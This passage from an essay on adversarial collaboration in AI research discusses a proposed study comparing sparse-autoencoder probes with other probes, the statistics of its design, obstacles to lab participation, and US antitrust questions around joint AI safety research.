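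Fifty tasks should be enough to tell the two main predictions apart. If the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.04, the 95 percent interval extends about $1.96 \times 0.04/\sqrt{50} = 0.011$ either way. An interval centred on either predicted value, 0 or 0.02, would exclude the other. A lead of 0.01 would count against neither prediction, because the interval would include both values. If the standard deviation were only 0.025, the interval around 0.01 would run from about 0.003 to 0.017. That would contradict both predictions, because SAE probes would have a real advantage but a smaller one than their supporters predicted.

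Each side could then propose one more experiment. The supporters might ask for smaller SAEs, since Goodfire suspects these carry over better. The sceptics might ask for several SAEs trained with different seeds, to check whether a win depended on one lucky SAE.

This study could not settle whether a classifier that people can inspect is worth a small loss of accuracy. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* warns that the method is likely to work less well when people disagree about values or what counts as valid evidence. Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic might therefore accept every number in the joint paper and still recommend different probes.

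### Why labs might not take part

Isch and colleagues point out that researchers who suspect their theory is weak may be especially reluctant to join. They suggest inviting people who have worked with a theory's main supporters but have less to lose. A company that sells a method also has a commercial reason to refuse. A lab that has already abandoned the method has little to gain from proving it was right to do so.

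Researchers also have career reasons to avoid adversarial collaboration. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* blames entrenched positions partly on a system that rewards novelty and discourages researchers from publishing null results. A joint study is likely to conclude that a method works under some conditions, which is harder to publish than a new method that outperforms all the others. Isch and colleagues recommend registered reports, which journals accept based on the study plan, before anyone collects data. Machine learning conferences could do the same, so that both sides would know from the start that even a dull result would count as a publication.

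The 2001 protocol would be hard to apply to closed models. It requires the arbiter to hold the data and allows the arbiter to publish even if one side withdraws, but a company would be unlikely to give an outsider the activations of an unreleased model or the right to publish results from it. The company could instead run the arbiter's code on its own computers and return only the scores, but it would have to agree to publication before seeing them. Readers would still have to trust that the company had run the code correctly. The illustrative study avoids this problem by using open models.

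An adversarial collaboration on probes needs little compute, but one on preference training needs far more if the tuning is done properly. Both also take a lot of researchers' time. Participants told Isch and colleagues that they had spent a long time arguing over methods, although some thought this saved trouble later.

A slow collaboration could also finish after the field has lost interest. Cogitate's organisers described their plans in a 2021 article and published the main results in 2025. In less time than that, DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority and Anthropic developed another tool for reading activations. Mellers and colleagues recommend strict deadlines, mainly because delay breeds discord. AI researchers also have reason to set them because their methods soon go out of date. They could also test claims that would still matter if another tool replaced SAEs, such as that classifiers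 relying on a few concepts cope better with new kinds of text.

### Does joint research raise antitrust problems?

Competing companies also have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts generally treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal whatever the reasons behind them, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

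An agreement to pause development whenever a model fails a safety test could fall under the stricter rule, because the companies would be promising to restrict what they produce. A company that decides independently to pause runs little risk, since a violation requires an agreement.

The lawsuit that chatbot subscribers filed on September 18, 2026 concerns this kind of restriction. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports their allegation that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

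Joint research on methods does not in itself raise the same issue. A study that compares probes on open models leaves every company free to build, price and release whatever it likes, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already prescribes that test for organisations that develop technical standards, as Felstead notes, and it also covers joint research ventures. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also acknowledged, in joint guidelines that applied until 2024, that consumers can benefit when competitors collaborate.

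The risk would rise if researchers used the project to exchange release dates, prices or plans for unreleased models, or if the companies agreed not to sell products that used the losing method. An independent arbiter would not remove this risk. Felstead considers a scheme in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if any lab's model fails, and concludes that this arrangement could still work like a joint restriction on output. The labs could avoid this risk by publishing the study and then deciding separately what to do about it.

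Legal uncertainty can still discourage a harmless project. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows, and Felstead argues that the possibility of a case may deter companies even if their fears are unfounded. University researchers could run the illustrative study without any lab's participation, because the models are open. They would need people who had argued for SAE probes and people who had argued against them, but these people would not have to represent their employers.
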